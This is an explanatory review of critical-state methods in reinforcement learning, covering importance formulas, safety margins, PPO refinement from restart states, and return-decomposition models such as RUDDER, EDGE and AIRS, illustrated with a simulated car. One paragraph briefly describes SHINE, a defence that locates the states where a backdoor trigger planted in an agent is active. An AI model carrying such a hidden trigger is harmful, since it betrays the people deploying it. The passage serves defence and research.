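# Critical states in reinforcement learning: explaining an agent's failures and retraining from them

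## Agents, trajectories and critical states

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that brings more reward. An attempt may last hundreds of steps, but a few of them often determine the outcome. A critical state is one in which the choice of action strongly affects the expected result. Researchers look for these states to explain why a trained agent fails and to choose the points from which to train it further.

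Suppose a simulated car that has learned to drive through traffic changes lanes and, some steps later, hits another car. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar case. Several steps could explain the crash. The damage occurs at impact, but by then the cars may be too close for steering or braking to help. A little earlier, hard braking might have prevented the crash. Earlier still, the car changed lanes, without which the two cars would not have shared a lane. Choosing between these steps requires a way to express how much an action changes what happens later, which the basic concepts of reinforcement learning provide.

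### The car in the language of reinforcement learning

The state is the condition of the environment at one time step. In a driving task, it includes the road and the position and speed of every vehicle on it. The agent usually receives only part of the state, called the observation. In *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), a driving simulator also used in later studies of critical states, the car receives 240 distance readings that reach 50 metres in all directions, its own steering, heading and speed, its distance to the road's edges, and the relative position of checkpoints along the route. The observation therefore leaves out a vehicle 60 metres away, even though that vehicle is part of the state. Papers in this field often use "state" for both.

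An action is what the agent does at one step. In the driving task of *RICE*, the agent outputs two numbers between −1 and 1, which the simulator converts into steering, acceleration and braking. A lane change is therefore a series of small actions, though it is easier to treat it as one choice. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. A policy may always pick the same action in a given state, or it may assign a probability to each action and sample one.

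After each action the environment returns a reward. At every step but the last, Li and colleagues reward the car for the distance it has gained along its lane, plus a tenth of the ratio of its speed to 80 km/h. On the last step the reward is +10 if the car has reached its destination and −5 if it has crashed or left the road. The sequence of states, actions and rewards from start to end is called a trajectory, or episode.

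The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. Li and colleagues use 0.99, so a crash 40 steps after the lane change counts as about −3.3 at the time of the lane change, and an arrival 200 steps away counts as only 1.3 of its 10 points. All else equal, a measure of importance based on discounted returns will therefore give more weight to steps close to the outcome.

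Three more quantities are based on expected future return. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. "Expected" means an average over the ways the episode could continue, since the traffic and the policy's actions may both vary. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

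Some invented numbers for the car make the differences visible:

| Moment | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Open road, no traffic near | keep lane: 8.0 | change lanes: 7.9 |
| Just before the lane change | keep lane: 8.0 | change lanes: 2.0 |
| One step before impact | brake: −4.8 | swerve: −4.9 |

The entries are action values. The choice of action hardly matters on the open road or one step before impact, when every action has a very low value. Only the middle row describes a critical state, because its actions lead to very different returns. A low value alone therefore does not indicate that a state is critical, since the decisive moment may already have passed.

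Suppose the policy changes lanes in that middle state three times out of four. Then V is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5. The advantage of changing lanes is −1.5, and the advantage of staying in the lane is +4.5. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities. Changing lanes here is a mistaken action, meaning one with a clearly lower action value than another available in the same state.

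A state can be critical even when the agent handles it well, as when another vehicle cuts in and the car brakes just in time. Cheng and colleagues point out in *RICE* that further training from a critical state brings little if the agent has already settled on the best action there. Whether a state is critical also depends on the policy. If the agent merged skilfully, the same lane change might be worth 7.5 instead of 2.0, and the state would lose its importance even though nothing on the road had changed.

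### Explaining an action and explaining an outcome

Much of the work on explaining reinforcement-learning agents tries to identify which parts of an observation mattered to a single action. The usual product is a saliency map, an image with the influential regions highlighted. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) presents a recent version called VisionMask, which trains a separate network to score every feature of the state between 0 and 1 for each possible action. Laying an action's scores over the image highlights the regions that lead the agent towards that action. For the car, such a map might highlight the gap in the next lane or a slow lorry ahead.

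That could be quite informative about the lane change, provided somebody already suspects the lane change. An episode of 300 steps has 300 sets of maps, and none of them ranks one step above another. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) was an early paper to make this objection. It argued that explanations of individual actions do not show how sensitive the final reward is to what happened at each step, so they are of limited use for finding out why an agent failed its task. Its alternative was a step-level explanation, which scores each step of an episode by how much it mattered to the outcome.

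*StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the game of Pong to illustrate the idea of a critical state. Just after the agent has hit the ball back, it can move its paddle at random for a few steps with probably no effect on the result, because the ball is travelling away. When the ball is about to reach the paddle again, a random move will probably lose the point. A step-level explanation should score the later steps high and the earlier ones low, whereas a saliency map would likely highlight the ball in both.

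The two sorts of explanation can work together. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes SHINE, a defence that Yuan and colleagues built in 2024 against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in an agent. SHINE first locates the states in which a trigger is probably active, then isolates the features that drive the agent's decisions in those states. One could analyse the crash in the same order, first finding the step and then checking whether the policy had responded to the other car at all.

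Cheng, Yu and Xing sort explainable reinforcement learning into explanations of features, states, training data and the model itself. Saulières (2026) covers more than 250 papers in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, finds no agreed classification, and proposes sorting explanations by whether they target a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a particular action. Critical states fit more than one of Saulières's categories, because they can explain a single episode but also appear in summaries that give a user an overview of a policy.

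### Further training with PPO

Finding the decisive step is useful in itself, but a developer also wants to stop the car from crashing. Training a new agent from scratch can be very expensive. In *RICE*, Cheng and colleagues cite AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, which needed more than a month on specialised chips to reach grandmaster level. They put the cost of retraining such an agent in the millions of dollars. Researchers are therefore interested in refinement, which means training an existing agent further to remove its remaining errors.

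Most of the studies use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO works in rounds, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes the steps of a single round. First, the agent runs its current policy and the program records what happens. The program then estimates the advantage of each recorded action, using a second network that has learned the value function. Finally, it adjusts the policy to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. The next round uses the new policy. For their driving experiments, Li and colleagues collected 8,000 steps per round and trained on them 20 times in small batches.

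The difficulty is how far to move in one round. The advantage estimates come from the old policy's driving and say little about a policy that drives very differently. PPO therefore tracks the ratio between the new and the old probability of each recorded action, and maximizes the average of

min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where A is the estimated advantage and "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, suppose keeping to the lane had a probability of 0.25 and turned out well. The objective rewards raising that probability to 0.30. Beyond that point there is nothing more to gain in this round. The clip removes an incentive and does not build a wall, so a probability can still drift past the limit. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the effect as an approximation to a "trust region", a zone around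 the old policy, without the heavier computation that an earlier method needed to enforce one.

The simplest refinement is to continue training with PPO at a lower learning rate. For the crashing car, this has two weaknesses. If the dangerous situation comes up on one trip in twenty, most of the recorded steps show uneventful road. And if the policy nearly always changes lanes in that situation, the data include few examples of staying in the lane, so the agent has little evidence that staying is better. The agent can get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small adjustment improves although a quite different policy would do better. Starting training at the lane change gives the agent more practice with the situation but does not by itself make it try staying in the lane, so some refinement methods also give the agent a bonus for exploring.

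### Going back to a saved state

Training can begin at the lane change only if the car can be put back there, which is often easy in a simulator. In MetaDrive, every object, such as a vehicle, an obstacle or a piece of road, has one command that reads its state and another that sets it. A restart state is a state, other than the usual starting one, to which the simulator is reset so that training begins there. With the lane change as a restart state, the car can meet the same gap in traffic thousands of times without first driving up to it.

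Resets matter just as much for explanation, because they let a researcher replay an episode with a different action, which is impossible after a real accident. The researcher restores the moment before the lane change, makes the car keep to its lane, lets the policy drive on, and compares the return with that of the original episode. Repeating this often enough to average out chance gives a direct estimate of an action value. Without resets, researchers have to infer that value from recordings, as Guo and colleagues do in *EDGE*, which needs only the states, actions and rewards of past episodes.

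A reset may not reproduce the original state exactly. In *StateMask*, Cheng and colleagues return to a critical step by replaying the recorded actions up to that point, which reproduces the state only if the environment responds the same way each time. In MetaDrive, the surrounding vehicles can either follow rules that react to the agent's car or repeat recorded real-world paths without reacting. With recorded paths, a "what if" experiment may mislead, because a driver who would have braked for the car in its new position drives on.

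Nobody can restore the traffic on a real road to its state ten seconds ago. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this in *RICE* and suggest instead training the agent to reach the critical state through intermediate goals taken from the recorded trajectory. They also argue that the need to restore earlier states matters little in practice, since developers train most such agents in simulators anyway. That argument seems fair for driving research, but it is weaker for a system whose failures appear only after it has left the simulator.

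### The test environments

The same few environments recur throughout the literature. In the six games below, the descriptions follow the versions in *StateMask*.

- Pong: a simple table-tennis video game, in which the agent moves one paddle against a rule-based opponent and an episode ends after one point.
- You-Shall-Not-Pass: two simulated humanoid robots face each other, and one tries to run across a line while the other blocks it.
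- Kick-And-Defend: two humanoid robots play out a football penalty, one as kicker and one as goalkeeper.
- Connect 4: two players drop tokens into a grid of six rows and seven columns, and the first to line up four wins.
- DouDizhu: a Chinese card game in which a "landlord" plays against two cooperating "peasants", and the side that first empties a hand wins.
- StarCraft II: a real-time strategy game of gathering resources, building an army and destroying the opponent's base.
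- The MuJoCo robots: simple bodies in a physics simulator, among them the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the running HalfCheetah, which must move forward, and Reacher, an arm that must bring its fingertip to a target.
- MetaDrive: the driving simulator described above, in which *RICE* has a car cross a flow of traffic and reach its destination.

The tasks differ in when the agent receives reward. In all six games the reward depends on who wins, so it comes only at the last step of each episode and doesn't show which earlier steps mattered. The robots and the car ordinarily receive reward at almost every step, but these rewards can also mislead. A car speeding towards a collision still earns points for progress, so its rewards look normal until the final −5.

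The rewards alone, then, do not reveal the decisive step, which leaves three problems. The first is finding critical states when the true action values are unknown. Researchers have estimated these values with value networks, fitted models to recorded episodes, and interfered with the agent's actions in the simulator. The second is checking the chosen states, since the decisive moments in an episode are not labeled. The common test randomizes the agent's actions at the chosen steps and measures how much the return changes, while some studies ask human viewers instead. The third is determining whether retraining from the chosen states repairs the agent. A better score does not settle this, because the agent has also had more training, and restarting from almost any point along its path might help by showing it more varied situations. The result should therefore be compared with a random-state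 control, in which the agent is retrained the same way but from states drawn at random from its own trajectories.

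## Measuring a state's importance from action values

The most direct way to find a critical state is to measure how far apart its action values are. Some agents already compute these values as they run. Q-learning, for example, trains a network to estimate Q(s, a) for every action, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. The deep Q-network (DQN) is a widely used version. A state's score is simple to calculate from these estimates, but researchers have used several formulas, which do not always rank states the same way.

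### The formulas and their origins

The oldest formula comes from research on teaching. Torrey and Taylor, in *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), studied a teacher agent that suggests actions to a student agent but may do so only a limited number of times. The same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. To decide which states deserve advice, the teacher can compare the highest and the lowest action value:

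I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Amir and Amir (2018) used this formula in *HIGHLIGHTS* to summarize an agent's behaviour for people. Their program scored every state in 50 of the agent's Ms. Pac-Man games and kept five high-scoring states, each within a 40-step clip.

Huang and colleagues proposed two alternatives in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), as Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, report. One replaces the lowest value with the average over all actions:

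I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − meanₐ Q(s, a)

The other measure uses the entropy of the policy instead of action values. The entropy is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. It is high when the policy spreads its choices evenly and low when the policy nearly always picks the same action, so low entropy counts as a sign of a critical state.

Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, compare the best action with a default policy of the researcher's choosing. Their agent has an extra "lazy" action that hands the decision to the default policy, and it pays a fixed fee whenever it decides for itself. The lazy gap is

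G(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − (average of Q(s, a) under the default policy),

with future fees included in Q. Jacq and colleagues prove that the best possible agent takes control only where this gap exceeds the fee. If the default policy acts uniformly at random, the formula is the same as highest minus average, apart from the fees. If the default is a human driver, a large gap marks the situations in which the driver most needs help.

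Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, begin with uncertainty about the return. Some of it comes from not knowing which action the agent will take now, and the rest from everything that happens afterwards. They define a state's importance as the amount by which the variance of the return falls, on average, once the action is known. This works out to the variance of the action values,

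I(s) = Varₐ[Q(s, a)],

with every action counted as equally likely. For continuous actions such as steering angles, they estimate it from 1,000 randomly sampled actions.

Karino and colleagues tested the idea in a maze of 121 cells divided by a cliff with a single gap. The variance was highest at the gap. They then had a learning agent take the best action it knew 95% of the time in critical states and explore as usual elsewhere. The median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path fell from 22,815 to 6,450, which suggests that the formula had found states where a random move is harmful.

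Identifying critical states from importance scores requires a cut-off. Karino and colleagues call the top 10% of states critical, so their method finds critical states even in an environment that has none, a limitation they acknowledge. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe the other common choice, a fixed threshold on the gap between a state's highest and lowest action values. A fixed threshold can leave an episode with no critical states, but somebody has to choose it separately for each task because reward units differ between tasks.

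### Three moments on the road

Suppose the car from the previous section can now keep its lane, change lanes or brake. The next table gives invented action values for three moments and the scores calculated from them. For the entropy row, the policy picks each action with probability proportional to e raised to that action's value.

| | Open road | Just before the merge | Just before impact |
|---|---|---|---|
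| Keep lane | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| Change lane | 10 | −5 | −5 |
| Brake | 9 | 8 | −4 |
| **Highest minus lowest** | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| **Highest minus average** | 0.33 | 5.67 | 0.67 |
| **Variance** | 0.22 | 44.2 | 0.22 |
| **Entropy (low = critical)** | 1.02 | 0.37 | 0.98 |

All four measures pick out the merge, and none marks the moment before impact as critical, although its values are the lowest.

The measures start to give different results when there are more actions. If the car has a fourth option, swerving off the road, worth −20 both on the open road and at the merge, highest minus lowest is 30 in both places and no longer distinguishes them. Highest minus average still does, at 7.75 against 11.75, though less clearly than before. Amir and Amir warn of this problem in *HIGHLIGHTS*, noting that when many actions are available, the worst may be one that no agent would ever consider.

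Variance can also rank states in the wrong order. Grushin and colleagues imagine a state with 21 actions, in which the policy's choice earns 100 and each of the others earns −100. In a second state, the 21 rewards run from −100 to 100 in steps of ten. Following the policy matters far more in the first state, because every alternative there is terrible, yet the variance is about 1,814 in the first state and about 3,667 in the second. The highest reward minus the lowest is 200 in both states, so it doesn't distinguish them. The highest reward minus the average is about 190 in the first state and 100 in the second, which ranks them correctly.

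Jacq and colleagues compared measures in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure. The difference between the highest and lowest action values mostly reflected how close the agent was to the treasure, as expected with discounted rewards. The difference between the best and second-best action values was about equally large all along the best route. Only the lazy gap singled out the key, the doorways and the treasure. However, Jacq and colleagues had proposed the lazy gap themselves, and they compared the measures only visually and in this one environment.

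Their Atari experiments give stronger evidence that few states matter. With a random default policy, an agent playing Breakout learned to take control only shortly before the ball reached its paddle. In Gravitar, agents came close to the score of a standard DQN while choosing fewer than 10% of their actions themselves. But the share varied by game. In Zaxxon, an agent that chose just under 30% of its actions reached only about 80% of the DQN's score.

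### Critical states and mistaken actions

If the car keeps its lane at the merge, the state is still critical, but nothing has gone wrong. None of the formulas takes the chosen action into account, so they give the same score to a narrow escape and to the start of a crash. To find mistakes, one needs the loss from the chosen action:

loss(s, a) = maxₐ′ Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

At the merge, the loss is 0 for keeping the lane, 2 for braking and 15 for changing lanes. On the open road and just before impact, no action has a loss above 1.

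Three of the earlier formulas summarize this loss over the actions the agent might have taken. The highest action value minus the lowest is the largest possible loss, the highest minus the average is the expected loss of a random action, and the lazy gap is the expected loss when the default policy chooses the action.

Which quantity is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to trust the car wants to see how it acts in critical states, including those it handles well, while someone investigating a crash wants the steps with the largest losses. The same distinction separates two strategies in research on teacher agents, "importance advising" and "mistake correcting". An agent can also do badly through many small losses outside critical states, as when a car brakes needlessly every few seconds and arrives late.

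A large loss can occur even when the decision itself does not need repair. If the car would fail to complete any lane change safely, even a well-timed one has a low action value, and the steps that follow may need repair instead.

### Error-prone states without action values

*BET* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) looks for states in which an agent is likely to make mistakes, using only recordings of the agent's states and actions. Its method, the Backbone Extract Tree, assumes that an agent seldom errs in regions where it consistently takes the same action.

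The program sorts the recorded states by the action taken, divides each group into clusters of similar states and stores the centre of each cluster as a representative state. It then assigns each recorded state to the action whose centres are nearest on average, and repeats the clustering within each branch to build a decision tree that imitates the agent. It treats states far from every representative state as error-prone.

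The tree imitates the agent well. In Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, it scored 282.6 on average, against 283.3 for the original agent and −309.7 for a standard decision tree. In a three-against-three StarCraft II battle, it won 88.2% of games, against 94.2% for the agent and 81.5% for the best competing imitator.

A faithful copy does not prove that the marked states contain errors. As evidence of errors, Liu and colleagues offer a toy dataset, where the risky areas lie along the boundaries between classes, and a StarCraft II example, where the agent has trouble telling situations that call for attack from those that call for "hit and run". They leave a closer study of the error-prone states to future work.

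BET detects indecision, which may accompany errors but is different from them. In the car example, keeping the lane and changing lanes are equally good on the open road, so the agent may switch between them in nearly identical states. The tree would mark these states as error-prone even though neither choice is a mistake. Changing lanes at the merge is the agent's worst mistake, but if the agent always does it, its recorded actions are perfectly consistent and the tree would mark the state as safe.

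### When the value estimates are wrong

The action values in the table were assumed to be correct, but a real agent has only estimates, and a flawed agent's estimates may be wrong exactly where it errs. Suppose the car changes lanes because its network estimates the value of doing so at 11 instead of −5. If the other two estimates are correct, the highest value minus the average drops from 5.67 to 1.33, and the merge looks much less important.

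The loss is an even worse measure. If it is computed from a Q-learning agent's own estimates, it is always zero when the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, however bad that action is. An agent's own values can therefore be used to identify its mistakes only when it acts against those values, as it may when it explores at random. Finding other mistakes requires values from another source, such as a better agent or repeated simulation.

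In teaching, the teacher had no access to the student's internal workings and had to judge states by its own knowledge, so this problem did not arise in the same form. Amir and Amir instead used the values of the agent they were summarizing. They recognized that a weak agent might miss states that people would consider important, and suggested combining the estimates of several agents. In their viewer study, people clearly preferred the summaries only for the best-trained agent. One possible explanation they gave was that the weaker agents' values were less accurate.

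Many agents don't learn action values. PPO, for example, learns a policy and the state value V(s), but not Q(s, a). Researchers can use the policy's probabilities instead, as with entropy, but these measure how strongly the agent prefers an action, not how much the choice affects the return. PPO keeps raising the probability of the better action even when its advantage is tiny, so a well-trained policy can become nearly certain on the open road, where the choice hardly matters. Low entropy would then mark large parts of the journey as critical.

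Consecutive states also tend to have similar values. If one moment before the merge scores high, its neighbours probably do too, so a list of the five highest-scoring states may show the same incident five times. To avoid this, *HIGHLIGHTS* waits 50 steps after selecting a state before it considers another. A variant compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. These rules make the summary more varied, but they do not determine which of several neighbouring steps was decisive.

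A single step may also be too short to affect the outcome. The car can correct one bad steering action at the next step, so the action values at each step may be close together even though the lane change as a whole decides the outcome.

### True criticality and its proxies

Grushin and colleagues address several of these problems by defining importance through an experiment. The true criticality of a step is the expected drop in discounted return if the agent takes n random actions in a row from that step and then goes back to its policy:

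c(t, n) = (expected return under the policy) − (expected return with n random actions first)

To estimate it, they save the simulator's state at step t and let the agent continue normally. Then they restore the state at least ten times, randomize the next n actions in each trial, and average the difference in return. They used n from 1 to 32 and added trials until the likely sampling error was small enough. The method does not depend on the agent's value estimates, and a larger n captures the effect of a whole manoeuvre. However, collecting the data for two agents in each of two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider, took about a week on one desktop computer.

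They therefore treat the quick formulas as proxies to be checked against true criticality. In each game, one agent was trained with the APE-X algorithm and had action values, so its proxy was the highest value minus the lowest. The other was trained with A3C and had only action probabilities, so its proxy was the largest log probability minus the smallest.

The proxy matched true criticality only loosely. In Beamrider, many moments with high proxy values had a true criticality near zero when only a few actions were randomized. In Pong, the A3C agent won almost every point, yet its proxy values were too low in a range of important situations, so evidently an agent can play well without providing a good measure of importance.

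Because the proxies were unreliable, Grushin and colleagues converted them into safety margins. A safety margin is the number of random actions the agent can take before its expected loss exceeds a chosen limit, with about 95% confidence. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, at the stricter of two limits, the margin averaged 3.1 actions over an episode and 0.5 actions at one step before the agent was destroyed.

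True criticality can also miss an agent's mistakes. For n = 1, it equals the value of the agent's usual action minus the average value of all actions. If the car keeps its lane at the merge, that is 10 − 4.33 = 5.67, the same as highest minus average. If the car changes lanes, it is −5 − 4.33 = −9.33. The score is negative because a random action would be better on average than the agent's own, so a search for high criticality would miss the mistake that caused the crash. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge that their definition assumes a good policy. Comparing with the best possible policy would fix this, but that policy is usually unavailable.

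The proxy did somewhat better here. Its value was in the top 5% just before 47% of the A3C agent's losses in Beamrider and 22% of the APE-X agent's, both well above the 5% expected by chance. Grushin and colleagues suggest that the network has learned from similar situations in which the right action mattered a great deal. An agent can thus be wrong about the best action but right that the choice is important. Even so, a reviewer who looked only at the top 5% of moments would have missed more than half of the A3C agent's losses and more than three quarters of the APE-X agent's.

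### Adding closeness to the goal

In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) multiply the difference between the highest and lowest action values by a second term meant to capture the agent's progress towards its goal. Of several candidates for this term, the absolute value of V(s) divided by the value of the goal state worked best. They average the product over an episode to rank whole trajectories.

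They tested the measure on recordings of PPO agents made throughout training, so the recordings included both good and bad runs. PPO does not estimate action values, so they divided the continuous states into discrete ones and built a table of action values from the agent's value network. In Lunar Lander, the five trajectories ranked highest by the new measure had an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps. The five chosen only by the difference between the highest and lowest action values had an average reward of 117, and all ran to the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link arm, the difference was slight, with 68.8 steps for the new measure and 70.0 for the other.

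Next, they replayed the best of the top-ranked trajectories. At each state, they forced an action other than the original and then let the policy continue. For the trajectory selected with the new measure, every alternative led to a lower reward in Lunar Lander and a longer run in Acrobot, whereas some alternatives improved on the trajectory selected with the older formula.

These results show that the new measure is good at picking out successful runs, but the recorded rewards would already have identified those, and finding the decisive step in a failed run is a different task. The extra term could also hide a critical state. If the car keeps its lane at the merge one time in three and changes lanes otherwise, V is 10/3 − 10/3 = 0, so the product is zero at the step that decides the outcome.

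The replays may be more useful than the ranking for diagnosing failures. When forcing a different action leads to more reward than the original one, the agent has probably made a mistake there, and this evidence comes from the simulator rather than the agent's estimates. Clifford F and colleagues also found that ranking explains little about a fully trained agent, because nearly all its trajectories are equally good. For such agents, they propose finding the few critical states within a single trajectory and replaying only from those.

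## Finding critical states in recorded episodes

Several methods work from only logs of past episodes and their outcomes, without the agent's action values or a simulator. They train a model to predict an episode's outcome, then look for the steps on which the prediction depends. Because they treat the agent as a black box, they also suit PPO agents, which have no action values, and agents whose developers keep the networks private. Their main weakness is that a step can predict a failure well without having caused it.

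### Crediting the steps that change the forecast

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, introduced an early method of this kind. Their purpose was to speed up learning when the reward comes only at the end of an episode. They train an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of it. At every step the network forecasts the return of the whole episode from what has happened so far, and each step's credit is the change in the forecast:

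credit at step t = forecast at t − forecast at t − 1

The credits add up to the final forecast, and a correction at the end makes up for any remaining error. Reward therefore moves to earlier steps without changing the total, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same.

Suppose the car from the earlier sections changes lanes half the time when it reaches the merge. Its expected return is 10 if it stays in its lane and 2 if it changes. To keep the numbers simple, all reward comes at the end and there is no discounting. An accurate forecast for a trip that ends in a crash might develop like this:

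| Event | Forecast | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The car reaches the merge | 6 | |
| It changes lanes | 2 | −4 |
| The vehicle ahead brakes hard | −3 | −5 |
| The car brakes too late | −5 | −2 |
| Impact | −5 | 0 |

The impact gets no credit, because the crash was already certain. The largest drop comes when the vehicle ahead brakes, which was not the agent's decision.

This mixing of decisions and events is part of the method. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the ideal credit for a step is Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), the difference between consecutive action values. With all reward at the end, that difference splits into two parts:

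credit = A(sₜ, aₜ) + [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)]

The first part is the advantage of the agent's choice. The part in brackets measures luck, meaning how much better or worse the new state is than the agent could have expected. Luck averages out over many episodes, which is why the method works for training, but it can dominate the explanation of a single crash. The credits also don't reveal a mistake the agent always makes. If the car changed lanes every time, the forecast at the merge would already be 2, and the lane change would get no credit.

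A late state may also contain a summary of everything before it. If the last frame of a game shows the score, the network can predict the return from that frame without using the actions that won the points. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They counter it by giving the network the differences between successive states instead of the states themselves. In their Atari experiments the network also received the current frame, so this only partly solved the problem. In Bowling, where the reward arrived at the end of the episode, the method still sensibly moved it to the actions that steered the ball into the pins. They warn that the method can produce spurious credits and has trouble with very long episodes.

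Later researchers have split returns in other ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a method, IRCR, that spreads the return evenly over all steps. Its parts add up exactly to the return but rank no step above another, so a split can fit the return without showing which steps mattered. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) criticizes the common assumption that each step contributes independently, and models the contributions as dependent. *RREDCoT* (2026) adapts RUDDER's decomposition to segments of a language model's written reasoning. All of this work is mainly meant to improve training, and explanation is at most a by-product.

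### How EDGE weighs the steps

Guo and colleagues designed EDGE to explain trained agents. It processes the states, actions and final reward of each recorded episode in three stages.

The first stage is a recurrent encoder, a network with a memory like the LSTM's. It turns each step into an embedding, a short list of numbers that reflects the current state and action and what came before. A second, small network turns the last step's embedding into one that represents the whole episode.

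The second stage is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that expects similar inputs to have similar outputs. EDGE measures the similarity of two embeddings on a scale that is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The model assigns each step a number, f, by adding two components:

f = α₁ · f(step) + α₂ · f(episode)

The step component compares individual steps within and between episodes, so two similar lunges for the ball should receive similar numbers. The episode component compares whole episodes. In Pong and Kick-And-Defend, Guo and colleagues found that this measure grouped the recorded episodes into two clusters, one of wins and one of losses.

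The third stage is a linear predictor:

predicted reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T

The weights w are the step importances. A penalty on their size pushes many of them towards zero, so a few stand out. For games that end in a win or a loss, the model has a separate set of weights for each result. Guo and colleagues put the weights at the end of the model because some earlier designs weighted the steps at the input and then passed them through another network, which could use the steps in ways the weights did not reflect.

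The Gaussian process takes the most computation, because fitting it exactly requires comparing every recorded step with every other. Guo and colleagues used 21,500 training episodes of Pong with 200 steps each, or 4.3 million steps. The table of similarities would have about 18.5 trillion entries and take up about 74 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Exact fitting would also require inverting this table, which takes computation that grows with the cube of the number of steps.

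EDGE avoids this with inducing points, a small set of representative points that the model learns during training. It estimates the outputs at these points, then infers the output at each recorded step from that step's similarity to them. For Pong, 100 inducing points were enough, so the table to invert had only 100 rows and columns. The two robot games needed 600. More points improve the approximation but lengthen training, though going from 200 to 600 in Kick-And-Defend added only about 14%.

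### Weights for all episodes or for one

EDGE gives each time step a weight that is the same in every episode, so its explanation is global, meaning that it describes the agent's episodes as a group. This may be acceptable in Pong, where the same agent's games start and develop similarly. In driving, step 40 may be the merge on one trip and an empty stretch of road on another, because traffic held the car up. If the merge can fall anywhere between steps 30 and 60, its importance is spread over about thirty weights, and none may stand out. Guo and colleagues pad all episodes of a game to the same length so that the step numbers line up, but the same event can still fall at different steps.

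The method can explain a single episode in two ways. The first starts with the globally important steps and adds the steps of that episode that correlate strongly with them. The second replaces the fixed weights with a small network that calculates new weights for each episode. It did slightly worse than the fixed weights in tests of how much the chosen steps affected the result, possibly because the extra network overfitted the training data.

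Yu, Guo and colleagues built *AIRS* (2023) around episode-specific weights. They argue that an analyst investigating a failed run needs to know what mattered in that run, and that a global ranking is too generic. They designed AIRS for four applications: driving in MetaDrive, altering malware until it evades a detector, "selfish mining" (withholding newly mined cryptocurrency blocks to gain an unfair share), and moving through a company's computer network after breaking into one machine.

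AIRS also begins with a recurrent encoder, which turns each state into an embedding x. Two further networks, θ and g, process every embedding, and the model predicts

reward = θ(x₀)·g(x₀) + θ(x₁)·g(x₁) + … + b,

where b is a constant. The importance of a step is the absolute value of θ(x), which depends on the episode. A term in the training objective encourages similar episodes to have similar weights, so that a trivial difference between two trips does not produce two unrelated explanations.

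AIRS also filters the steps before ranking them, discarding those whose states have little correlation with the final reward across the recordings. In the mining task, every tested method's scores dropped quickly without this filter. But the filter uses the same list of step numbers for every episode, so it brings back part of the problem that the episode-specific weights were meant to solve.

In both models, a step's weight can differ from its contribution. In AIRS, a step with θ = 4 and g = 0 adds nothing to the predicted reward, yet it ranks above a step with θ = 2 and g = 3, which adds 6. The same can happen in EDGE, where the contribution is w times f but the explanation uses only w. The absolute value in AIRS also hides whether a step helped or hurt.

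### Keeping the frames that predict the return

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) presents the Deep State Identifier, which needs only videos of the episodes and the return of each one. This makes it useful when the actions weren't recorded.

The method trains two networks in alternation. A return predictor learns to estimate the return from the video. A detector gives each frame a mask value between 0 and 1, and multiplying the frames by these values fades out the ones with low scores. The detector learns by minimizing a weighted sum of three losses:

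- The importance preservation loss is the predictor's error when it receives only the masked video. Keeping this error low forces the detector to retain the frames that the prediction needs.
- The compactness loss is the sum of the mask values, so it favours keeping few frames.
- The reverse loss is the negative of the predictor's error on the discarded frames. Minimizing it makes that error large, so that no useful frame remains among the discarded ones.

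The researchers removed loss terms to check that each was necessary. With the importance preservation loss alone, the detector marked every frame as critical, which satisfies that loss trivially. Without the reverse loss, it marked no frames, and without the compactness loss, it marked most frames.

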